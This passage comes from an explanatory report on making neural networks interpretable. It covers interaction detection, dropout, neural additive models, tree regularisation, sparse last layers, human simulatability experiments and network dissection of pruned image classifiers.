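where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. Ten units with ten inputs can reach 1,024 regions, one for every combination of units being on or off, with only 110 weights.

Depth can raise the maximum much further. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) recounts a proof that deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. But real data may fall in far fewer regions than the maximum. For the Boston house values, for example, REFANN needed about 67 equations, although its networks could have required well over a thousand.

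Interactions between inputs matter more for readability than the number of linear regions. Suppose each of ten inputs feeds its own hidden unit and no other. The network can have 1,024 regions, but its output is a sum of ten simple functions, each flat up to some point and sloping after it, so a reader needs only ten small graphs. The exclusive-or network has just three regions, but separate graphs for its two inputs can't describe it, because the effect of each input depends on the other.

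### Finding interactions in the weights

Tsang and colleagues used the fact that interacting inputs must meet at a hidden unit to find interactions without testing every possible combination. They calculate the strength of the interaction between inputs i and j as

strength(i, j) = Σₛ zₛ × min(|wₛᵢ|, |wₛⱼ|),

where the sum runs over the units s in the first hidden layer, and wₛᵢ is the weight from input i to unit s. The factor zₛ is an upper limit on how strongly unit s can affect the output. To calculate it, multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path from the unit to the output, then add up the results for all the paths.

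In the exclusive-or network, both units have input weights of 1, and their output weights are 1 and −2, so the interaction strength is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Pruning the earlier toy network from six weights to three, which left y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), reduced its interaction strength by only about 1%, from 1.01 to 1.

The formula uses the smaller weight because a unit that receives almost nothing from one of two inputs can't combine them much. Tsang and colleagues compared six kinds of average on functions with known interactions, and they detected the most interactions with the minimum. But the formula only covers interactions in the first hidden layer, so it misses those between inputs that are first combined in a later layer. It also gives a strength of 2 to the cancelling example above, which has no interaction.

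In their main test, Tsang and colleagues trained networks with an L1 penalty on data from ten invented functions and ranked every pair of inputs by interaction strength. They scored the rankings by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting one. The average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves, a much slower method based on decision trees. One of the weakest results came from a function containing √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²). The networks had separate branches for single inputs, and these branches approximated the term fairly well with three separate curves, so the weights showed little sign of the true interaction.

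Tsang and colleagues then checked how many interactions real data needed. They started with a model in which every input had a separate effect, and added the top-ranked interactions until it predicted about as well as a full network:

| Data | Inputs | Interactions needed (median) | Inputs per interaction (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Bike rentals | 12 | 12 | 4.7 |
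| Signs of the Higgs boson | 30 | 11 | 4 |
| Letters A–M or N–Z | 16 | 1 | 16 |

For house prices, two pairs of inputs were enough, and the stronger pair was longitude and latitude, which a person can view as a map. For letters, the method found a single interaction among all 16 inputs, which doesn't simplify anything. Some of these groups may be larger than necessary, because the method often merges several overlapping pairs into one larger interaction.

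### Penalties that leave interactions mixed

Even when the data contains only simple interactions, a network may not keep them apart. In *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (2018), Tsang, Liu and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 100 units on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, in which the two pairs do not interact. They used either an L1 or an L2 penalty, then set weights below some threshold to zero and counted the units that mixed the pairs.

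Relatively few units in the first hidden layer mixed the two pairs of inputs. In the second layer, nearly all the units that captured either pair mixed it with the other, whatever the penalty or threshold. A person reading this network unit by unit would keep finding interactions among four inputs that the function does not have.

The count is limited evidence because a unit counted as mixing the pairs if nonzero connections linked it to all four inputs and the output, however weakly it responded to some of them. The networks also weren't repeatedly pruned and retrained, which might have separated the pairs better.

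Penalising large weights also does little to discourage interactions in the function as a whole. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, trained networks on 25 random inputs and a random output, so any effect the networks learned was false. Strong weight decay reduced the false interactions only modestly, and even stronger weight decay made the networks give the same output for every input.

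### Dropout

Lengerich and colleagues got better results with dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly sets some inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step. If dropout removes each input with probability p, a group of k inputs survives intact with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5, a single input survives 50% of the time, a pair 25% and a group of four 6.25%. The network therefore has fewer chances during training to learn interactions among many inputs.

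But there are many more large groups to learn. Twenty-five inputs form 300 pairs, 2,300 groups of three and 12,650 groups of four. The two trends only roughly cancel out, though Lengerich and colleagues describe them as effectively doing so. With p = 0.5, an average of 75 pairs survive each step, compared with about 790 groups of four.

In the tests on random data, dropout reduced false effects overall, and reduced interactions among many inputs the most. Dropping inputs reduced these effects in networks with 32 or 128 units per layer, but dropping hidden units had little effect in the larger networks.

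Dropout can also suppress real interactions. Demand for New York's shared bikes depends on combinations of factors, such as the hour and the day of the week, and networks predicted it best without dropout. Lengerich and colleagues also added artificial interactions to a set of newsgroup posts and reported that less dropout worked better when the interactions were larger. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy with a three-input interaction was between 39% and 41% at every dropout rate from 0 to 0.5.

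### Networks that keep inputs apart

A more direct approach is to build a model that can't combine inputs freely. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For yes/no outcomes, an S-shaped curve then converts the sum into a probability. A person can read each input's contribution off a graph and add them up. Rich Caruana and colleagues used this kind of model to discover the misleading link between asthma and lower risk in the pneumonia records.

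A version of the additive model called GA²M adds terms for chosen pairs of inputs, and people can view each term as a heat map. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that additive models typically include at most a few interactions, each between two inputs.

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) used a small neural network for each curve. This amounts to removing every connection in an ordinary network that would let two inputs combine before the output. These models were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as other additive models.

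Neural Interaction Transparency, the method that Tsang and colleagues proposed in 2018, lets the user choose how many inputs may interact. It divides a network into 20 blocks that meet only at the output, and uses the L0 gates of Louizos and colleagues to control which inputs each block receives. If the user sets a limit of K inputs per block, the penalty is

max(0, largest number of inputs in any block − K) + λ × average number of inputs per block.

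The first part enforces the limit, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes the blocks towards using even fewer inputs. Once the blocks are within the limit, the connections stay fixed and training continues without the penalty.

The table compares these models on three data sets. For house prices and bike rentals, it gives the typical error, scaled so that always predicting the average would score about 1. For readmission to intensive care within 30 days, it gives the AUC, which is the chance that a patient who returned got a higher predicted risk than one who didn't.

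| Model | House prices (error) | Bike rentals (error) | Readmission (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Separate curves (GAM) | 0.506 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Curves and pairs (GA²M) | 0.435 | 0.307 | 0.73 |
| NIT, up to 2 inputs per block | 0.448 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| NIT, up to 4 inputs per block | 0.43 | 0.240 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary network | 0.445 | 0.22 | 0.771 |

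Limiting interactions to pairs made predictions almost no worse for house prices and only slightly worse for readmission. For bike rentals, it raised the error by about 40% compared with an ordinary network, and using only a separate curve for each input more than doubled the error.

In one run on the readmission data, which has 40 inputs, the whole NIT model consisted of six curves and four heat maps. Someone could study all ten in a few minutes, and some of them are surprising. For example, the predicted chance of readmission fell as patients' scores on a scale of mortality risk rose, a pattern that Tsang and colleagues confirmed in the data. This may be because the sickest patients often died and so couldn't be readmitted. If so, a low prediction wouldn't mean that a patient was doing well.

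This approach works less well for images. Tsang and colleagues also trained models to tell cats from deer using 3,072 pixel values. With up to 20 pixel values per block, NIT matched the ordinary network's AUC of 0.860. But nobody can graph a function of 20 inputs, so the model kept its accuracy without becoming readable.

### Different curves, same predictions

Even simple functions can mislead people when inputs are correlated. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Then x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 3x₁ − x₂ all make the same predictions, although only the last suggests that x₂ lowers the output. Chastaing (2011) explains in *Generalized ANOVA Decomposition for Dependent Variables* that correlation also makes it hard to say how much of the variance is due to each input.

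In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found similar discrepancies in real data. They trained several kinds of additive model to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Three models with similar accuracy had very different curves. The effect of race ranged from none in one model to strong in another, and the length of a defendant's stay mattered in some models but not in others.

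The model that showed no effect of race came from a training method that favours using few inputs. Chang and colleagues warn that a model like this can appear unbiased because it has shifted the effect of race onto correlated inputs, such as postcode. Removing inputs can also make predictions worse for small groups without much effect on overall accuracy. When Chang and colleagues removed race from a model that predicts income, its overall loss rose by only 0.15%, but its loss for the 311 Native Americans in the data rose by 5.6%. A pruned network could have the same problems, because pruning usually aims to preserve overall accuracy.

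Curves can still reveal problems that accuracy scores don't. In a model of deaths in intensive care, Chang and colleagues noticed that risk dropped sharply where a measure of lung function was exactly 332. Doctors rarely took this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had replaced missing values with the average, 332. Two kinds of additive model showed the drop clearly, but a third, which used smooth curves, blurred it.

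Adding pairs creates another ambiguity, even when inputs aren't correlated. For example,

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1.

Each input seems to have its own effect as well as a joint one on the left, but only a joint effect on the right. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by using functional ANOVA to move as much as possible out of the pair terms and into the separate curves. Each row and column of a pair's heat map then averages zero. Before they applied this correction to a model of California house prices, its heat map of longitude and latitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. The correction changed the map without changing any predictions, but its result depends on an estimate of how often different inputs occur.

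Researchers still generally regard additive models as readable. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) counts both GAMs and GA²Ms as interpretable. *Neural Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape* (Thielmann and Kneib, 2023) extends the neural version to predict the full distribution of outcomes instead of just the average.

Other researchers have looked for interactions in ordinary networks by hiding some inputs and seeing how the output changes. *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that interactions among a few inputs carry over from one example to another better than interactions among many.

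These measures are also ambiguous. Suppose both inputs to the exclusive-or network are 1, and hiding an input means setting it to 0. The output is 0 when both inputs are hidden, 1 when only one is hidden, and 0 when neither is hidden. One way to describe this is that each input adds 1 and the pair subtracts 2, although functional ANOVA gave neither input an effect of its own.

*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) uses two kinds of joint effect, one that needs all the inputs in a group and one that needs at least one of them. Many combinations of effects can fit the same outputs, so the method picks the one with the smallest total size, which amounts to an L1 penalty on the explanation instead of the weights. The resulting explanation of exclusive-or is +1 if at least one input is present and −1 if both are, which is close to how a person would say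 it, "one or the other, but not both".

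## Training for short explanations, and testing them on people, 2017 to 2021

L1 and L2 penalties reduce the number or size of a network's weights, which researchers hope will also simplify its function. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) penalised the length of the explanation, which was a decision tree. TREPAN had fitted a tree to a network only after training, so the tree could not influence what the network learned. Wu and colleagues fitted trees repeatedly during training and pushed the network towards functions that a small tree could imitate. They wanted doctors to be able to simulate the result by hand.

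### Adding the size of a tree to the loss

Wu and colleagues used a tree's average path length to measure how hard it is to simulate. This is the average number of yes/no decisions needed to reach an answer for each example. If 800 of 1,000 patients get an answer after one question and the other 200 after three, the average path length is (800 × 1 + 200 × 3) / 1,000 = 1.4. Counting all the questions in the tree instead would penalise long branches even if only a few patients reached them.

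The method works like this:

1. Run the network on the training examples and round each output to yes or no.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts these answers from the inputs, and cut any branches that don't help on separate validation data.
3. Calculate the tree's average path length.
4. Train a second, much smaller network to predict this path length from the main network's weights.
5. Multiply the predicted path length by a constant λ, add it to the main network's loss, and update the main network's weights.

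The second network is necessary because the true path length, like an L0 penalty, gives training no useful gradient. A slight change in a weight usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally changes it abruptly. The second network produces an estimate that changes smoothly. Its inputs are all the weights of the main network, which can number in the tens of thousands, and each training step supplies only one new example. Wu and colleagues therefore added examples with random weights and discarded old ones as the main network changed. On their speech data, training took a little under twice as long as with an L2 penalty.

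They first tried the method on points in a square, where the network had to separate the points above a parabola from those below it. With strong L1 or L2 penalties, the network's boundary became a straight line, which fitted badly. With a strong tree penalty, it became a few horizontal and vertical steps that roughly followed the curve. When the trees were limited to about five decisions, the tree penalty gave the most accurate networks.

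The main tests used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward in their hidden units. The first data set had hourly measurements from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and the networks predicted five outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator. The second covered 53,236 people with HIV, whose visits were four to six months apart. The third had recordings of 630 English speakers, and the networks had to identify consonants that stop the flow of air, such as "b" and "g".

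Wu and colleagues trained networks with many strengths of each penalty, fitted a tree to every one, and compared networks whose trees were equally long. The table shows how much higher the AUC was with the tree penalty than with L1 or L2. (An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.)

| Task | Average path length | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes | 2–10 | 0.05–0.1 |
| HIV: dangerously low count of CD4 immune cells | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
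| HIV: trouble taking the drugs as prescribed | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Consonants in speech | 20–30 | 0.05–0.1 |

Wu and colleagues tried ordinary L1 and L2 penalties on weights at a wide range of strengths, but these did not produce accurate networks that a short tree could imitate. Combining the two penalties gave no visible improvement over using either alone. They did not test repeated pruning and retraining, which removes far more weights than a penalty usually does.

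The comparison also favours the tree penalty because it uses average path length, which the penalty minimises. Each question in these trees tests one input against a threshold, so a tree needs many questions to approximate a sloping boundary such as x₁ > x₂, even though that rule is easy to read. In Wu and colleagues' results, logistic regression on the speech data has 27 parameters, few enough to write on an index card, but the tree that imitates it has an average path length of 23.5. A network with a long tree may therefore still have a short description of another kind.

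### How short the trees can get

The detailed sepsis results, in an appendix, are less favourable. Path lengths here are totals for all five outcomes, so a length of 50 means about ten decisions per outcome.

| Model | Total path length | AUC for needing a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hidden units, no tree penalty | 94 | 0.878 |
| 100 hidden units, λ = 70 | 61 | 0.881 |
| 100 hidden units, λ = 2,000 | 48 | 0.834 |
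| 100 hidden units, λ = 5,000 | 26 | 0.675 |
| 100 hidden units, λ = 8,000 | 13 | 0.503 |
| 5 hidden units, no tree penalty | 45 | 0.880 |
| Logistic regression | 32 | 0.824 |

A moderate penalty shortened the trees by a third without hurting the network's performance. With stronger penalties, the network performed much worse than logistic regression when the trees took about five decisions per outcome, and no better than chance when they took about three.

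For sepsis, using a small network worked at least as well as penalising the tree. The network with five hidden units has 645 parameters instead of 41,400, and without any tree penalty it got a shorter tree and a better AUC than the large network with λ = 2,000. This wasn't true for HIV, where a network with five hidden units predicted death with an AUC of 0.68 and a total path length of 58, while a network with 100 units and a tree penalty reached an AUC of 0.82 with a total path length of 54.

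### When the tree and the network disagree

A sepsis specialist who looked at the trees said they helped him decide whether to trust the network. The tree for ventilators used measurements of breathing, which he thought sensible. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about what the data had left out. People made the same kind of discovery with the pneumonia model and its rule about asthma.

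The doctor was reading a tree that only approximated the network the hospital would use. Wu and colleagues measured how often the two gave the same answer on test examples. Agreement ranged from 81% for the strange tree, which predicted deaths in hospital, to 93% for the tree that predicted deaths among people with HIV. An odd rule in the strange tree might therefore reflect a flaw in the network or only a flaw in the imitation. The AUC figures above are also for the networks, so a doctor who worked through a tree by hand would not necessarily get predictions that good.

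Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) argued in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* that perfect agreement between the network and the tree would be undesirable, because the network should be free to do something more complicated on examples that a small tree handles badly. That is a good reason to keep the network for making predictions, since the hospital could use the tree alone if the two agreed perfectly. But it also means that the tree is most likely to be wrong about the network on the hard cases, which are the ones a doctor would most want explained.

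They also acknowledged that a small and faithful tree may not exist for a complicated problem. So they split the inputs into regions that experts already treat differently, such as surgical and cardiac patients, and gave each region its own tree. The penalty applied mainly to the region with the longest tree. Penalising the sum of the path lengths worked less well, because the network could lower the sum by giving every input in one region the same answer.

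On an invented problem with five regions and 250 noisy training points, the results were as follows:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for everything | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| A tree per region, penalising the sum | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| A tree per region, penalising the longest | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The gain is partly due to extra information, since the networks with regional trees were given the regions. Regional trees also did better on real data about bank customers, incomes, wine and intensive care, including some where an algorithm had chosen the regions. But people have more to read, since five outcomes and five types of care unit require 25 trees.

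An intensive-care doctor who saw nine of these trees liked how they divided patients into groups and asked for changes, such as moving oxygen levels nearer the top of a tree. An HIV specialist was able to simulate the trees. Both reactions are encouraging, but neither paper tested how accurately a group of people could predict the network's outputs.

### One sparse layer on a dense network

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) ran an experiment of that kind on much larger networks. They simplified the last layer of each network and left the rest unchanged.

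The last layer of an image classifier is usually linear. The earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer scores each class by taking a weighted sum of them. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, has 2,048 features, so its last layer has about two million weights when it is used with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

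Wong and colleagues kept the features fixed and trained a new last layer with the elastic net, a mixture of the L1 and L2 penalties. For weights β, it adds

λ × [α × Σ|β| + (1 − α) × Σβ²/2]

to the loss. The L1 part removes most of the weights, and the L2 part makes features that carry nearly the same information enter the layer together, instead of leaving the choice between them to chance. Starting with λ so high that every weight was zero, they lowered it in small steps, which gave a series of layers from empty to dense. They then picked the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

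For ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to reach 72.2% accuracy, down from 74.0%. The table also shows each layer's accuracy using only its highest-weighted features, ten per class for images and five for text. The text models are versions of BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into features in much the same way.

| Task | Dense layer | Dense, top features only | Sparse layer | Sparse, top features only |
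|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.3% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Positive or negative review | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Toxic or harmless comment | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

The five largest weights of the dense review classifier are a poor guide to how it works, because a model using only those weights does barely better than chance. The sparse version keeps its full accuracy with only its five largest weights. The classifier of places is an exception, because its dense layer could already be understood from its five largest weights and sparsity only made it less accurate.

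Wong and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to test whether people could use the sparse layer. Each worker saw five features that the network used to recognise a class, but was not told which class. Each feature was shown as a synthetic picture designed to activate it strongly, next to its weight. The worker then predicted which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. Over about 1,000 tasks for each layer, workers were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for random guessing. With the sparse layer, they were right 57% of the time even when the highest-scoring photograph showed something other than that class, so they were doing more than recognising the object.

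This is good evidence that sparsity in the last layer helps people predict a network's behaviour, but the test was lenient in some ways. The experimenters chose photographs with very different scores, one of them from the top 0.01% for the class. Five features are also a fair sample of the about 39 that the sparse layer used per class, but a tiny part of the 2,048 in the dense layer. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) makes a similar criticism of simulation tasks in general, that they seldom present "the whole truth" of a model at once.

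Wong and colleagues also fitted a sparse layer to a classifier of toxic comments. Other researchers had retrained this classifier because it treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer showed that the retrained version treated these words as strong evidence that a comment was harmless, so Wong and colleagues predicted that adding one to a toxic comment would hide the toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments changed the verdict 74% of the time with the sparse layer and 62% of the time with the original dense layer. The sparse layer therefore let them predict what the original network would do on new inputs, which is this report's standard for readability.

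### What feeds the last layer

Each class score is a weighted sum of the features, with no interactions between them. All the interactions between pixels happen in the earlier layers, which Wong and colleagues left dense. They explained a feature by showing what activates it, but nobody could follow how the network computes the feature.

Pictures of the features in an ordinary ImageNet classifier are often hard to make sense of, so the experiment with workers used a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its images. This network's features look more like things people recognise, but its accuracy was only 61.2%, and it fell to 57.7% when Wong and colleagues made the last layer sparse. Most of the accuracy lost for the sake of readability came from the training that made the features recognisable, and much less came from cutting weights.

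### People working through models by hand

Wu and colleagues assumed that fewer decisions make a model easier to simulate. Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested a similar idea on 1,000 people in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a check and said they had tried their best. Each person got a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small ReLU network with three units per layer. The models used two to five inputs with names like "a" and "b", so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject.

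For the regression and the network, people followed a worksheet through every multiplication and addition. They had to say whether the model's answer was yes or no. Then one input changed slightly and they had to give the new answer, with their old calculations in view but no worksheet for new ones. Someone guessing would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

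| Model | Right output | Right after the change | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% for networks is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. People who had just calculated a network's output step by step still had little idea how it would respond to a small change. Simulatability is therefore a weaker property than readability, even for a network with a handful of units, because people can carry out a procedure without understanding what it does.

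Part of the reason may be that the worksheets included unnecessary arithmetic. In the last step, people calculated 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answered yes if the result was over 0.5. That happens exactly when the total is positive, so anyone who understood the formula could have skipped the calculation. In Slack and colleagues' printed example of a network, one unit's input weights all appear as zero and its bias is negative, so it always outputs zero, but people still had to fill in its sums. Deleting every weight that appears as zero would leave 13 of the 18 weights and give the same answers. Nobody in the experiment used a pruned version, so it can't show how much pruning would have helped.

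Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each model needs, such as looking up a value, comparing two numbers or adding them. In their example, an answer five levels down a decision tree takes 17 operations and one ten levels down takes 32. For every kind of model, people took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. According to the abstract, accuracy also falls as operations increase, but within a single kind of model this was clear only for trees. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No tree or regression took that many, so it is unclear whether people failed because of the number of operations or the type of model.

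Wu and colleagues described trees with average paths of up to 25 decisions as small enough to simulate by hand. At the same rate of three operations per level, a path of 25 decisions takes about 77 operations, more than twice as many as in the ten-level example.

### Fewer inputs, shown or hidden

The models in that experiment differed in many ways besides length. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, isolated the effect of the number of inputs. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a model. The simpler model was

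price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other model added six more inputs, such as the number of rooms and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary flats, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from what they saw.

In the first experiment, 998 people used one of the four versions and 252 had no model. Before seeing each prediction, people tried to guess it. Those who saw the two-input formula did best, with errors about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than everyone else's, going by the reported test statistics. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave a similar result. Those who saw the eight-input formula did worst, even compared with people who used the eight-input model without seeing its formula.

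For these participants, eight familiar inputs with no interactions were already too many to be useful, which is a modest argument for models with fewer inputs. Zhang and colleagues count a linear model with very many inputs as interpretable as long as each input means something, and that may be right for an expert with time to study the model.

Understanding the model better did not improve people's decisions. On ordinary flats, people who could see how the two-input model worked followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing how it worked, and all of them would have done better by copying the model. In a third experiment, with 1,000 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far participants moved from their own first estimate towards the model's, and again found no meaningful difference.

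### Missing a visible mistake

The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's formula corrected its price for overpriced flats less than people who couldn't, even though the formula could show why the price was too high. One of these flats, which was invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, mostly because of the bathrooms. People who could see the formula gave estimates roughly $37,000 closer to the model's price in the first experiment, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. In the second experiment, the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations.

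The gap disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw any model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the odd flat, and that looking at the flat first prevented this. They tested this explanation in a fourth experiment with 800 people, using only the two-input model. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the formula again corrected the price less, by about 0.4 standard deviations. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. This fits their explanation, although they did not measure what people were looking at.

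The participants were ordinary people doing a short task for a dollar or two, and doctors or engineers might behave differently. Using a model also differs from checking it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the formula themselves, saw that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the flat's other features, and invented the overpriced flats to exploit this. They remark that finding such a flaw in a hidden model would have taken much more work.

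## What pruning does to image classifiers

The models of flat prices had at most eight inputs, so their formulas fitted on a screen. An image classifier typically takes in about 150,000 numbers, and its formula is too long to display usefully. Researchers who asked whether pruning makes these classifiers more interpretable have therefore relied on indirect evidence, mainly saliency maps and names for what single units respond to.

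### Naming units automatically

Most of the classifiers they studied are convolutional networks. A convolutional unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so its output is a map of where it responds. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used these maps to name units. They put together a collection of images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, wheels, wood and the colour red. Most of the labels show exactly which pixels belong to the concept. The method names a unit in four steps:

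1. Run all the images through the network and find the level that the unit's output exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Mark the regions of each image where the output is above this level.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that belong to both the marked regions and the concept, and divide by the number that belong to either.
4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest ratio, provided the ratio is above 0.04.

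This is a lenient standard. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,000, and 80 pixels are in both groups. The ratio is 80/1,920, or 0.042, so the unit counts as a lamp detector, although 92% of the pixels it marks show something else. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

People also judged whether the automatic names fitted the image patches that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For these units, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that other people had written.

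Good accuracy doesn't guarantee units that people can name, because two networks can compute exactly the same function while one has far more nameable units. Bau and colleagues showed this by mixing the outputs of a layer's 256 units. With two units, for example, h₁ and h₂ would become (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The next layer can recover the original values by adding and subtracting, so the network's answers needn't change. After a random mixture of this kind, the layer detected 80% fewer concepts.

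Regularisation also changed the number of named units. When Bau and colleagues removed dropout from AlexNet's later layers, more units detected textures and fewer detected objects. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs during training to a standard average and spread, considerably reduced the number of concepts the units detected, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspected that rescaling makes it easier for training to mix the units.

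Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, applied dropout to the last convolutional layer and found that far fewer of its units matched a concept than without dropout. Dropout randomly disables units during training, so the network can't depend on a single unit to detect beds, and it learns to spread that information over many. Dropout may simplify the function a network computes, by reducing interactions among its inputs, while making individual units harder to match to concepts.

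Zhou and colleagues also tested whether named units matter by setting them to zero one at a time. Removing a unit for beds from a classifier of 365 kinds of place lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A person who knew this unit's name could have predicted which places the classifier would get wrong more often.

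### Concepts in a pruned network

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) used network dissection to choose between three hypotheses about how pruning affects interpretability. Pruning might make no difference until accuracy fell, improve interpretability by removing weights that obscured a simpler function, or reduce it by forcing the network to fit its concepts into fewer weights.

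In "Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks" (2019), Frankle and Bau trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and pruned it with lottery ticket rewinding, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round. The pruning removed connections but no units, so the last group of layers always had 2,048 units that could match a concept.

Frankle and Bau concluded that pruning made no difference to interpretability until accuracy fell. The number of concepts stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually, but only slightly until fewer than 10% remained. Accuracy matched the original network's down to 16.8% and was one percentage point lower at 10%. Three networks with different random starting weights gave similar results.

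The count stayed stable, but some units stopped matching a concept or matched a different one. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that had originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of those matched the same one, so only a little over half of the original labels still applied.

Network dissection also doesn't measure connections, so it can't detect one of the main benefits pruning might have for someone trying to understand a network. A unit that responds to dogs gets the same score whether it has a thousand inputs or ten, although ten would be much easier to trace. But removing 90% of ResNet-50's weights still leaves over two million to trace.

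A network can also have a unit for a concept without using that concept to reach an answer. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) estimated which concepts mattered by training a linear classifier to predict the class from concepts detected in the network's features. Before pruning, the three concepts with the largest weights for malignant skin lesions were all recognised signs of malignancy. When 23% of the network's weights were left, the top three included "typical pigment network", which had been the top concept for benign lesions before pruning.

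This could be a result of damage to the network. In the same study's test on bird species, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 48% with about 28% of the weights remaining. The concepts are also often correlated, like the colours of a bird's breast and belly, so their weights may be as unstable as the curves of the additive models.

### Predicting what activates a unit

Network dissection can find only the concepts on its list. A test without a list is to show a person some images that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then ask which of two new images activates it strongly. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the person with a program that rates how similar two images look. They called the result the Machine Interpretability Score, though others call it the Mechanistic Interpretability Score. For each new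 image, the program calculates

Δ = average similarity to the strongly activating examples − average similarity to the weakly activating examples.

The image that strongly activates the unit should have the higher Δ. If its Δ is 0.3 and the other image's is −0.1, the gap is 0.4, which favours the right answer. An S-shaped curve turns the gap into a probability of choosing correctly, and the score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs of images. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

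Across 767 units, these scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's success at the task, about as high as the noise in the human data allowed. The human data came from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which also reports no meaningful relation between how rarely a unit is active and how easily people understand it.

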